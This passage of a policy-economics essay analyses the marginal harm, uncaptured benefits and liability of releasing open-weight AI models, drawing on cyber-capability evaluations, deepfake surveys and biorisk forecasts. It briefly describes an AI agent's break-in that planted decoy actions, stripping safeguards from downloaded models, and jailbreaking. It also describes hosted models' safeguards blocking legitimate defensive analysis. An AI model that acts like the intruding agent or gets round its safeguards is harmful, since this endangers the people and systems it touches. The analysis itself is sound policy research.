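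Marginal harm is especially hard to estimate for a rare disaster. Suppose a release raises the chance of a deliberate epidemic by 0.02 percentage points a year, and an equally capable open model would have appeared six months later. The release then adds 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, to the chance of an epidemic. If millions of people might die, the expected harm could still be very large. An analyst can eventually check an estimate of fraud against the number of cases, but there may be no cases to check an epidemic estimate against until the disaster has happened. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their test covers only threats people have already thought of.

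### How soon a substitute arrives

If an equivalent model would soon have come out anyway, a release mostly makes harm happen sooner. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models match closed ones at hacking after four to seven months. The delay had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

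AISI tested with 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and with simulated networks, including the one used for the 32-step attack that Kimi K3 later completed once. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

Two other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index that combines several hacking tests. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed roughly the same while open models had become much more capable.

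| Open model | Closed model or level it matched | Test | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Short tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Short tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | Combined index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | New simulated networks | About 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights | AISI |

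Open models lag behind closed ones in general ability as well as in hacking. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

AISI sees the delay as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A longer delay reduces harm only if defenders use the time, and four months is short for an organisation that updates its software once a year.

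But these figures compare open models with closed ones. The harm one open release adds also depends on how soon another open model would have matched it, and that can be much sooner. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and by 27 July anyone could download Kimi K3, which did better in the same hacking tests. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, attackers who could run Kimi K3 would have waited less than two months for a stronger model. On this reasoning, GLM-5.2 added at most about two months of harm from those attackers.

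### Downloadable and usable

Many attackers could not run Kimi K3 themselves, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and Moonshot recommends using 64 accelerators, far more than most individuals or small gangs could buy. OpenAI designed the smaller gpt-oss model to run in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have, and some image models run on a phone. This difference in hardware may be one reason the evidence of harm is much clearer for sexual images than for advanced hacking, since the people who make such images already have the equipment they need.

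Commey accounts for this with a second delay, ℓ, between the release of the weights and the day on which a given user can put them to work. If T is the time until the same user finds a substitute, use begins at

min(T, ℓ)

which means whichever comes first. Suppose a gang would need eight months to obtain the machines for Kimi K3, and a smaller model of equal ability appears after five. The gang will use the smaller model, and Kimi K3 has added nothing to the harm it does. The same release might immediately help a government agency that already has the machines.

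An attacker who lacks the hardware to run a model can pay a hosting company to run it. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Hosting restores some of the control that the developer gave up, because the host knows which model it is running. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosts to monitor or restrict the model's use. An attacker who wants to avoid hosts needs either enough hardware to run the model or a smaller model.

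A very large model therefore probably adds less harm in its first months than its test scores suggest. The gap between the harm and the scores narrows as chips get cheaper and as people use the large model to train smaller ones. DeepSeek published six smaller versions along with its R1 model in January 2025, so users without large machines had versions they could run immediately.

### Two developers a week apart

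The concept of marginal harm is hard to apply when two developers release equivalent models at almost the same time. Suppose developer A publishes its weights on 1 January and developer B publishes an equally capable model a week later. Attackers who have either model carry out 100 extra attacks a week, and having both is no more useful than having one. The attacks stop after 52 weeks, when defenders have fixed the flaws.

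| Who publishes | Extra attacks |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 5,200 |
| B only | 5,100 |
| Both | 5,200 |

If B is going to publish anyway, A's release adds only the first week's 100 attacks. Once A has published, B's release adds none. Their marginal harms add up to 100 attacks, but there would have been 5,200 fewer attacks if neither had published.

This is worse than the problem of small increases that compound, where the increases added up to the total, so charging each developer for its own share would have covered all the harm. In this case, 98% of the harm is not part of either developer's marginal harm. Even if each developer had to pay for all of its marginal harm (χ = 1), the two together would pay for only 100 attacks.

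Uncertainty removes part of the problem. When A decides, it may not know what B will do. If A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will publish a week later and a 10% chance that B never will, the expected number of attacks that A adds is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5,200 = 610

A small doubt about B therefore makes A's expected harm six times as large. A developer that defends a release by pointing to substitutes should be able to show that they exist or are very likely to appear soon, rather than rely on a general belief that somebody will eventually publish something similar.

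Another approach divides the total between the developers. A developer's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average number of attacks it adds across every order in which the developers could join the group. A adds 5,200 attacks if it joins first and 100 if it joins second, which averages 2,650. B adds 5,100 if it joins first and none if it joins second, which averages 2,550. The two shares add up to 5,200. This method shares out responsibility, and a court deciding whether a particular release caused a particular attack may reason differently.

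A rule that shares out the harm between the two developers would improve their incentives only if it applied to both. If it persuaded both to withhold their models, it would prevent all 5,200 attacks. If it persuaded only A, it would prevent just 100, because B's release would still cause the rest, and A could fairly complain that it had given up its profit for one week without attacks.

All of this assumes that B's decision does not depend on A's. In Habibi's economic model, a company is more likely to publish when its lead over the best open model is small. A's release would remove B's lead and so could cause B to publish. In that case A's release has added all 5,200 attacks, because B's model would not have been available without it.

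## Benefits the developer does not capture, and whether they offset the harm

The invented example so far includes $500m of expected harm to other people and no benefit to them. A real release also helps people who pay the developer nothing, such as a student who studies the weights or a business that gets a better price for a closed model because a free one exists. Opponents of the argument hold that these uncaptured benefits usually exceed the harm. If they are right, a developer that ignores both will still usually do more good than harm by publishing.

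Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July 2026, argues that open weights free customers from lock-in, widen access to AI, strengthen competition and help defenders against cyberattacks. By early August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. It does not estimate the benefits or the harm.

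Many of the signatories, such as Nvidia, Together AI and Groq, make money from open weights. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive shared the letter to argue against a possible ban. But Uber, Spotify and Siemens, which are mainly AI customers, also signed. These customers' self-interest is some evidence for the objection, because uncaptured benefits would go to companies like them, but we cannot infer from it whether they gain more than the victims of misuse lose.

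### What lower prices are worth

Lower prices are the benefit that economists have come closest to measuring. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models from many hosting companies. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. In summer 2025, open models there cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens (a token is roughly a word), compared with $1.86 for closed models. Nagle and Yue attribute the difference mainly to competition. Any company may host an open model, and as many as 19 companies offered the same model.

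For each week, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and test scores. They calculate that if all the customers of those closed models had switched, the total saving across the market in 2025 would have been about $24.8bn. This is their headline figure, but the customers did not switch, so it measures a benefit that open models could have provided and did not. Some customers may also have had good reasons to stay, such as the cost of switching or greater trust in the seller.

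Nagle and Yue also estimated how much users of open models actually saved in 2025, compared with buying the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. They put the savings at between $350m and $1.23bn, or 1% to 3.5% of all spending in the market. This is much smaller than $24.8bn because few customers used open models and the companies that sell closed models also offer cheap ones.

The true saving in 2025 was probably larger. The estimate leaves out people who ran models on their own machines or used fine-tuned versions. It also takes the prices of closed models as given, although Nagle and Yue think competition from open models probably holds those prices down. If closed models would have cost 5% more without that competition, their customers would have paid about $1.7bn extra in 2025 for the same use, which is more than the top of Nagle and Yue's range.

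The saving has probably grown since then. Open models handled about 20% of the tokens on OpenRouter in Nagle and Yue's data, and 69.1% in a later snapshot reported in Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*.

Only part of a customer's saving is a gain to society, because the rest is somebody else's loss. In 2025, the open model Qwen 235B cost $0.18 per million tokens and scored higher on two tests than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which cost $2.00. A customer who switched would have saved $1.82 per million tokens. Suppose that GPT-4.1 cost OpenAI $0.50 to run and that Qwen's price just covered its running cost. OpenAI would then have lost $1.50 of profit, so society would have gained only $0.32. Society also gains when lower prices lead people to use AI for things that were not worth paying for before.

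Nagle and Yue's estimates cover all open models together, but the benefit of one release depends on what else people could have used, just as its harm does. If an equally good open model would have come out a week later, the first release adds about a week of savings. A developer that accounts for substitutes when estimating harm should therefore account for the same substitutes when estimating benefit.

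### Research, privacy and competition

Other benefits are harder to value in money. Ramakrishnan notes that interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works internally, usually requires the weights. Open release lets academics and independent researchers do this research without working for the developer. If they discover a dangerous flaw, other developers can learn from it too. A developer could instead share the weights privately with researchers it trusts, but it would then choose who may examine its product.

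A customer that runs its own copy keeps its data private and controls when the model changes. Commey reports Meta's estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B this way cost about half as much as using OpenAI's GPT-4o. A government can also cut off a hosted model. Forlini (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the US government used export controls in June 2026 to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy this way. Even customers who use hosted models gain some security from knowing they could move.

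Ramakrishnan thinks open weights could also reduce the concentration of advanced AI in a few large companies. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) agree that openness brings in start-ups and outside researchers, but warn that technology giants can use it to entrench themselves. A company that dominates the market for chips, for example, might strengthen its position by giving models away.

Some effects are benefits or harms depending on whose interests are counted. Nobel and colleagues worry that America's adversaries could save years of work and billions of dollars by building on open models. For a company in one of those countries, the same saving is a benefit. Anyone estimating the benefits that the developer does not capture therefore has to specify whether the estimate covers one country or the whole world, and has to count harms to the same people.

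None of these benefits has a reliable price, yet they can determine whether a release is worthwhile. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control was the best policy in 31.5% of cases where the assumed benefits of openness were in the lowest quarter of his range, and in only 6.5% where they were in the highest quarter. These percentages depend on the assumptions he chose and are not probabilities, but they suggest that a reviewer who measured only a model's danger could easily reach the wrong decision.

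### Defence and the Hugging Face break-in

The signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Commey's formula for what a release adds, q e^(−λt), also applies to defenders. He assumes that defenders find substitutes at a rate of 0.70 a year, more slowly than sophisticated attackers do. Under these assumptions, after one year the release has added 50% of the model's full value to defenders, compared with 39% to sophisticated attackers.

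But this does not settle whether a release improves security. Let φ be the value of a unit of capability to defenders, or the damage it does in the hands of attackers. Let D, S and O stand for defenders, sophisticated attackers and opportunists, and let I be any extra loss that comes from being unable to recall the weights. At a given date, defence gains more than attack if

φ(D) × ΔC(D) > φ(S) × ΔC(S) + φ(O) × ΔC(O) + I

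Suppose the model is equally useful to all three groups, opportunists would never have found a substitute, and I is zero. After one year, the release has added 0.50 units for defenders and 1.39 for the two groups of attackers. To offset the harm, each unit added for defenders would have to prevent about 2.8 times as much damage as each unit added for attackers causes. A lower figure for opportunists would make release look better. The defenders' rate is also a guess. If defenders usually found substitutes faster than sophisticated attackers, release would add more for those attackers than for defenders.

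The best-documented case of open weights helping a defender is the response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by an AI agent to find out which passwords and keys it had reached and which of its actions were decoys. They first sent the records, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, to leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

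Hugging Face's team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the stolen credentials in the records never left the company. Z.ai presumably earned nothing from this work, so the help to Hugging Face was a benefit Z.ai did not capture. Z.ai did get worldwide publicity, which counts toward its own gain, π.

Forlini reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, took the incident as evidence against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models will do. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Hugging Face was more cautious in its written account. It wrote that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and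 advised other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

This case shows that safeguards on hosted models can stop legitimate defensive work during an emergency and that an open model can do the work instead, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Commey points out that nobody compared GLM-5.2 with other models on the same records, so its contribution is uncertain. Hugging Face did not name the providers that blocked it, and it is unclear how quickly they would have lifted the block if asked. The company also had the machines and experts to run a large model, and many small organisations do not.

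The case also does not show that the weights had to be public. Commey suggests that a developer could instead give organisations that handle serious attacks a private copy of a model in advance, or that a hosting provider could offer an emergency mode to defenders whose identity it has checked. After the break-in, OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its programme of trusted access for cybersecurity, which is a step in that direction. Such programmes help only the organisations they admit, and a small charity or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not know they need to apply until an attack has begun.

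### When a developer withholds too much

Benefits that the developer isn't paid for also explain Commey's other kind of error, in which a company that earns its money from hosting withholds weights whose release would have done more good than harm. He points out that the company keeps the advantages of hosting whether or not withholding the weights makes anyone safer.

A second hypothetical developer would lose $50m of hosting income by publishing its model's weights. The release would bring other people $400m of benefits and cause them $200m of harm. Society would gain a net $150m, but the developer would withhold the weights even if it expected to pay for none of the harm. Making it liable would only give it another reason to withhold them.

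Some evidence suggests that publishing models costs developers money at first. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate what openness is worth to model owners. It found that short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs over the same period, so owners must be publishing mainly for longer-term reasons. A developer that needs income soon may therefore withhold a model that a richer company would release.

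These cases weaken the claim that developers in general release too much, but they are consistent with the narrower claim that developers with a lot to gain from publishing will release some models that do more harm than good. The same company can publish one such model and only host another whose release would have done more good than harm.

### The example with benefits included

Return to the first developer, which gains $200m by publishing and causes $500m of expected harm to others. Suppose the release also creates $400m of uncaptured benefits. That is a generous figure for one model next to Nagle and Yue's estimate for all open models in 2025, but their estimate leaves out research, privacy and defence. The release is now worth

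$200m + $400m − $500m = +$100m

to society. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would still withhold the weights, and society would miss out on $100m.

Now suppose the expected harm is $700m. The release then costs society a net $100m, but a developer that expects to pay for 2% of the harm still publishes.

| Expected harm to others | Net value to society | Developer's payoff if it pays for 2% of the harm | Developer's payoff if it pays for all the harm |
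|---|---|---|---|
| $500m | +$100m | +$190m | −$300m |
| $700m | −$100m | +$186m | −$500m |

The developer makes the right choice in the first case if it pays for almost none of the harm, and in the second if it pays for all of it. Society gains from this release as long as the harm is below $600m. A developer that pays for 2% of the harm will publish if the harm is below $10bn, while one that pays for all of it will publish only if the harm is below $200m. Liability for 2% of the harm therefore allows damaging releases with harm between $600m and $10bn, and full liability prevents worthwhile releases with harm between $200m and $600m.

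Uncaptured benefits are a strong objection to the claim that most releases are harmful, because many open models are small and probably fall well below the $600m line. They are a weaker defence of present incentives, because the developer would make the same choice on either side of that line. Even very large public benefits give the developer little reason to find out which side a new model is on.

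In principle, an intermediate charge would lead to the right decision. The developer publishes if π is greater than χJ, and society gains if π + B is greater than J. The two conditions are the same when

χ = π / (π + B)

In the example, the developer captures $200m of the $600m in benefits, so it would pay for a third of the harm. If the harm were $500m, it would pay $167m, which is less than its $200m benefit, and would publish. If the harm were $700m, it would pay $233m and would therefore withhold the model. But a court or government would need to know B to set the right share, and B differs from one release to the next.

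### The dispute over full liability

Ramakrishnan draws on a similar idea from the legal scholar Keith Hylton. If an activity brings benefits that its owner does not capture, making the owner pay for all the harm will discourage too much of it. Ramakrishnan thinks the point is especially strong for general-purpose AI because its uses are varied. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft, even though society wants such a model to teach well.

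Ramakrishnan quotes an English judge who argued in 1880, in relation to dangerous machines, that a business should close if it can't pay for the damage it does. This argument works if the business's income reflects the full value of what it provides, but a vaccine maker, for example, isn't paid by people who avoid infection because others were vaccinated. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market.

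He prefers negligence because it lets courts consider benefits to other people when they decide whether a developer acted reasonably. In the example, a fully informed court could find the release with $500m of harm reasonable and the one with $700m unreasonable. The developer would pay for none of the harm in the first case and all of it in the second, and would make the right choice both times. This would work only if courts were willing to judge the decision to publish as well as the precautions, and could estimate the benefits with some accuracy.

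Weil favours strict liability with separate payments for the benefits. He accepts that AI development may help people who do not pay for it, but does not think this justifies developers passing their risks on to others. Governments can reward the benefits directly through grants, tax credits and prizes. Steven Shavell, a legal economist, also considers strict liability combined with subsidies the right response in principle, in a 2018 article that Ramakrishnan quotes. In the example, a developer that received $400m for the benefits and paid for all the harm would gain $100m in the first case and lose $100m in the second, so it would publish only the worthwhile release.

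Weil calls unpaid risk a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". In the example, at χ = 2%, the developer avoids paying for $490m of harm in the first case and $686m in the second. The benefit to other people is $400m in both cases, so the more harmful release gets the larger subsidy. Weil would accept this subsidy only if liability reduced the benefits by more than it reduced the harm, and there were no better way to reward the benefits.

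In reply, Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could work out the right subsidy. He thinks this would be hard enough for cars and harder for models whose uses nobody can list in advance. Paying developers after harm occurs might be easier, but he points out that it would amount to a public compensation fund for injuries caused by AI.

Second, Ramakrishnan argues that a general subsidy would leave developers too cautious about particular uses. Suppose a user asks for code that has both innocent and malicious uses. A developer that must pay for any resulting harm will want its model to refuse, however large a grant it has already received. Only a subsidy for providing that kind of code in those circumstances would change its mind, and he thinks legislatures are unlikely to create such detailed subsidies.

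His second reply is stronger for hosted models than for open weights. The developer of a hosted model can keep adjusting which requests the model refuses, while a developer that publishes weights makes fewer and larger decisions, mainly what to train the model to do and whether to release it. A prize for publishing a useful type of model, such as one for medical research, could influence those decisions without covering every possible request. But his first reply is stronger for open weights, because the developer has no record of how people use their copies and so cannot easily show how much good those copies did.

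Either proposal therefore requires someone to estimate the uncaptured benefits. Under negligence, a court makes this estimate after the harm, having seen some of the results. Under strict liability with subsidies, a government makes it in advance, but can set one payment for a whole class of models and correct it later. Ramakrishnan argues that until such payments exist, courts should not impose strict liability on activities with large benefits to others. Weil can reply that Congress already spends billions of dollars on AI subsidies, though he accepts that people may reasonably dispute how well those subsidies are targeted.

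Ramakrishnan also considers limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. He thinks even this could prevent good releases. For example, once powerful hacking models are common, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers, although he calls the balance between the two an open question. But defenders would already have such models too, so one more release may add little for either side.

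### Public benefit and carelessness

A developer might even claim that it should not be liable at all because it gives its model away. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces this idea to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. He calls the doctrine discredited and argues that a developer can still have a duty to take reasonable care when its release is generous and highly beneficial.

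In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) compares free software to donated food and blood. Society badly needs both kinds of donation, but contaminated donations can injure people. American legislatures have partly protected donors from liability, while mostly keeping them liable for negligence or for gross negligence (extreme carelessness). Choi proposes a similar compromise for free software and says that it extends in principle to open-weight models. A victim would have to prove either gross negligence or a failure to meet professional standards, which is harder than proving ordinary negligence. He would also make an exception for publishing academic research.

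Choi's position is therefore closer to Ramakrishnan's than it first appears. Both would make developers pay when they are at fault and let the public benefit limit how much the law requires of them. Ramakrishnan explicitly rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse.

The case for leniency is also stronger for volunteers than for large companies. Choi describes XZ Utils, a free program that one unpaid person maintained as a hobby and that is on hundreds of millions of computers. The threat of a lawsuit might make such a person stop. A company that expects to gain $200m from a release has more reason to continue and more money to spend on safety.

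Uncaptured benefits can justify a release, but they do not excuse the developer from preparing it carefully. In the earlier example, spending $20m on filtering the training data halved the $500m of harm. If the benefits stayed the same, the value of the release to society would rise from $100m to $330m. Filtering would be a mistake only if it destroyed more than $230m of benefits. That could happen in cybersecurity, because the knowledge that helps a model write an attack also helps it analyse one. Hugging Face, for example, needed a model that could read malicious code.

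## Estimates of the size of the gap

The invented example used assumed figures throughout. Calculating the gap for a real release would require estimates of four quantities: the harm the release adds, the cost of that harm in money, the share of that cost the developer expects to pay, and the value of the release to people who pay the developer nothing.

If a release adds N cases of harm at an average cost of v each, the total harm is J = Nv. The gap between the effect on other people and what the developer counts is then

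gap = (1 − χ)Nv − B

The gap is the net loss to everyone except the developer, after any compensation. In the example with $400m of uncaptured benefits and a χ of 2%, the gap is $90m if the harm is $500m and $286m if the harm is $700m. The gap exceeds the developer's payoff only in the second case, so only that release leaves society worse off. A negative gap would mean that the release leaves other people better off overall.

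None of the studies cited here measures all four quantities for any release. Some count victims or forecast disasters without separating open models from closed ones. Nagle and Yue's estimate of what customers saved covers only part of B. Bengio and colleagues say that even the first quantity, the harm that a release adds, is complex to estimate and depends on context.

Errors in some of the four quantities change the estimate of the gap more than errors in others. If the harm is $500m, raising χ from 1% to 5% lowers the unpaid part only from $495m to $475m, whereas a mistake about N can easily double or halve the unpaid part. The same error in χ matters much more for predicting whether the developer will publish than for estimating the gap. A developer that gains $200m from publishing will go ahead with up to $20bn of harm if it expects to pay for 1% of it, but only up to $4bn if it expects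 to pay for 5%.

### Frequent small harms

Sexual deepfakes of children are one harm that a large survey has covered. UNICEF's statement *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries were victims within a year. UNICEF and its partners surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, then scaled the answers up to the whole population. In some countries, 1 child in 25 reported that someone had turned their pictures into sexually explicit images.

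The total is rough because it rests on few affected children in each country. A national sample would include about 40 at a rate of 1 in 25, and only about five at a rate of 1 in 200. The survey also leaves out adults, other countries and children who never learned about the images. Still, it probably indicates the scale better than helpline reports, which number in the hundreds in Britain.

The 1.2 million covers every tool, including closed apps and ordinary editing software. Estimating the harm that open weights add also requires the share of victims who would not have been targeted without open models, and a cost per victim. None of the studies cited here gives either figure or reports what any developer has paid to such victims. The calculation below is therefore an illustration, and everything in it except the 1.2 million is an assumption.

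| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of victims that open models add | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Added victims a year | 12,000 | 120,000 | 600,000 |
| Cost per victim | $1,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Added harm a year | $12m | $600m | $6bn |
| What developers would pay at χ = 2% | $240,000 | $12m | $120m |

The highest total is 500 times the lowest. Most of that range comes from the first row, so the most useful new evidence would show which tools people used. Police can sometimes see which image model is on a seized computer, and recording these findings systematically would narrow the range more than a better cost figure would.

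The last row shows how much developers would have to pay each year to cover even 2% of the harm. In the middle column, 2,400 victims a year would each have to recover the full $5,000, which seems unlikely. A claim of that size is rarely worth a lawsuit against a technology company, particularly if the victim must first prove which model someone used. If developers have paid nothing so far, their share of past harm is 0% in all three columns.

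These totals cover all open image models together. One new release would account for much less, because people could keep using the earlier ones. Some costs also cannot be expressed as a figure per victim, such as the time police spend working out whether the child in a picture is real.

### Rare disasters

For a rare disaster, the developer's ability to pay limits χ even if the courts work perfectly. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a release adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is

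0.001 × $1 trillion = $1bn a year

If the disaster happens, a developer with $5bn of assets can pay at most $5bn. Leaving insurance aside, the most it can expect to pay is

0.001 × $5bn = $5m a year

which is 0.5% of the expected harm.

The probability appears in both lines, so it cancels out. If A is the developer's assets and L is the loss, then

χ ≤ A / L

whenever the loss is larger than the assets. This is convenient, because the probability of a disaster is the hardest number to estimate and the limit does not depend on it. A developer with $5bn could pay for all of a $5bn loss, 5% of a $100bn loss and 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss. A company with $200bn could pay for 20% of the largest one, so the limit is much less severe for the biggest technology companies than for a start-up.

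The true figure would be lower than the limit, because someone would have to trace the disaster to the model and a court would have to hold the developer liable. If each had a 50% chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay $1.25m a year, or about 0.13%.

A single release can cause both kinds of harm. Suppose it causes $100m a year of small harms, of which the developer pays 2%, as well as the $1bn of expected harm from a disaster. The developer then expects to pay $2m for the small harms and $5m for the disaster, which is 0.6% of the $1.1bn total. Its average χ is close to the figure for disasters because disasters make up most of the expected harm.

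The size of the gap still depends on how much the release raises the probability of a disaster. An increase of 0.1 percentage points gives an expected harm of $1bn a year, about the top of Nagle and Yue's range for what all open models together saved their users in 2025. If the increase were only 0.01 percentage points, the expected harm would be $100m a year, and fairly modest public benefits could outweigh it. Researchers have asked experts to forecast these probabilities because counting past disasters can't distinguish between them.

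### Forecasts of an epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey on this subject. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 59% of whom had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. It also recruited 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. TIME reports that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

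The main question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The researchers then described thirteen abilities that language models might gain and asked how each would change the forecast. The median rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most of the panel expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

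The panel also considered safeguards. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.25% on the assumption that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus in a laboratory, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies adopted a package of measures. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the package required the most advanced models to have closed weights and protection against "jailbreaking" (prompts that get round a model's refusals). It also required makers of DNA and similar molecules in major economies to screen their customers and orders.

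The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is not an estimate of what open release adds, because closed weights are only one part of the package and the parts affect one another. Closed weights would be more valuable alongside protection against jailbreaking, which does little if people can download the model and remove it, but less valuable if good screening of orders could stop some attackers whichever model they had used. The question also concerned a rule for all the most advanced models, whereas the marginal harm of one release depends on what other developers publish.

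If closing the weights accounted for one-tenth of the fall, all open releases together would add about 0.09 percentage points a year, close to the figure in the illustration above. If it accounted for half, they would add about 0.43 points. The survey provides no basis for choosing between these estimates.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, went a step further and put a money value on the harm. He considered only individuals and very small groups who might deliberately start an epidemic. His calculation has six parts:

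- how many people have the relevant education
- what share of them could make a virus
- what share someone would catch or stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
- how many people would die

He then asked what would change if AI helped another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack. In this scenario, the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%. He equates this to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100bn.

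That is roughly $8m per death. At the same rate, the $1 trillion loss in the earlier illustration corresponds to about 120,000 deaths, slightly above the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's question. If a single developer with $5bn of assets were responsible for the whole rise, it could expect to pay at most about $43m of the $100bn, or 0.04%.

Righetti gives a wide 90% range for the higher risk, from 0.15% to 13% a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and gave a somewhat smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti helped write the Forecasting Research Institute's study, so the two sets of figures are not fully independent.

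A laboratory trial has since allowed forecasters to check their views. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how an organisation called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt the kinds of laboratory task involved in making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and one group could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The inclusion of models without these safeguards makes the trial more relevant to open weights.

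The models did not measurably help. Of the group with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. Parry and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results, and the median forecasts were 27% with models and 12% without. After learning the outcome, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

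| Source | What changes | Annual chance before | Annual chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | AI matches the best team on the virology test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Williams and colleagues | Society adopts the package of safeguards | 1.25% | 0.4% |
| Righetti | AI helps more graduates to make a virus and plan an attack | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
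| Parry and colleagues | A new trial finds that AI makes novices five times as successful | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The type of event differs between some rows. Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by individuals and small groups, while Parry and colleagues include laboratory accidents and outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage.

The experts underestimated how soon models would pass a written test and overestimated how much models would help a novice in the laboratory. The 1.5% forecast depended on the written test, so it may have been too high for the models of 2025. Models had already passed that test when Parry and colleagues carried out their first survey, yet the median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%. This is some reason to doubt the fivefold increase, although the panels were different. The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

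Forecasters also disagreed widely with one another. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. For a $1 trillion loss, that range implies expected harm of between $50m and $10bn a year. These figures do not separate out the share of the risk that comes from AI, or the share of that from open weights.

### A simulation of four release policies

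Commey's simulation does compare open release with the alternatives, though with assumed numbers. It covers four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the developer hosts the model or approves each recipient.
- **Defender-first release:** selected defenders get the model early, and everyone else can download it up to two years later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with refusals and other default protections.
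- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes them at once without those protections.

The simulation scores each policy by its value to society,

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

where b is the flow of benefits, H is the expected harm and I is the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights. Harm rises faster and faster as attackers' abilities move ahead of defenders'. Default safeguards deter some opportunists but also slow legitimate defensive work, and sophisticated attackers simply remove them.

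Commey varied thirteen inputs, including how fast attackers and defenders find substitutes, how much opportunists misuse the model, how well the safeguards work and how large the benefits of openness are. He tested 2,048 combinations, spread evenly over the possible values, and recorded which policy scored highest in each. He then repeated this with narrower and wider input ranges.

| Best policy | Share of points, main ranges | Share of points, wider ranges |
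|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
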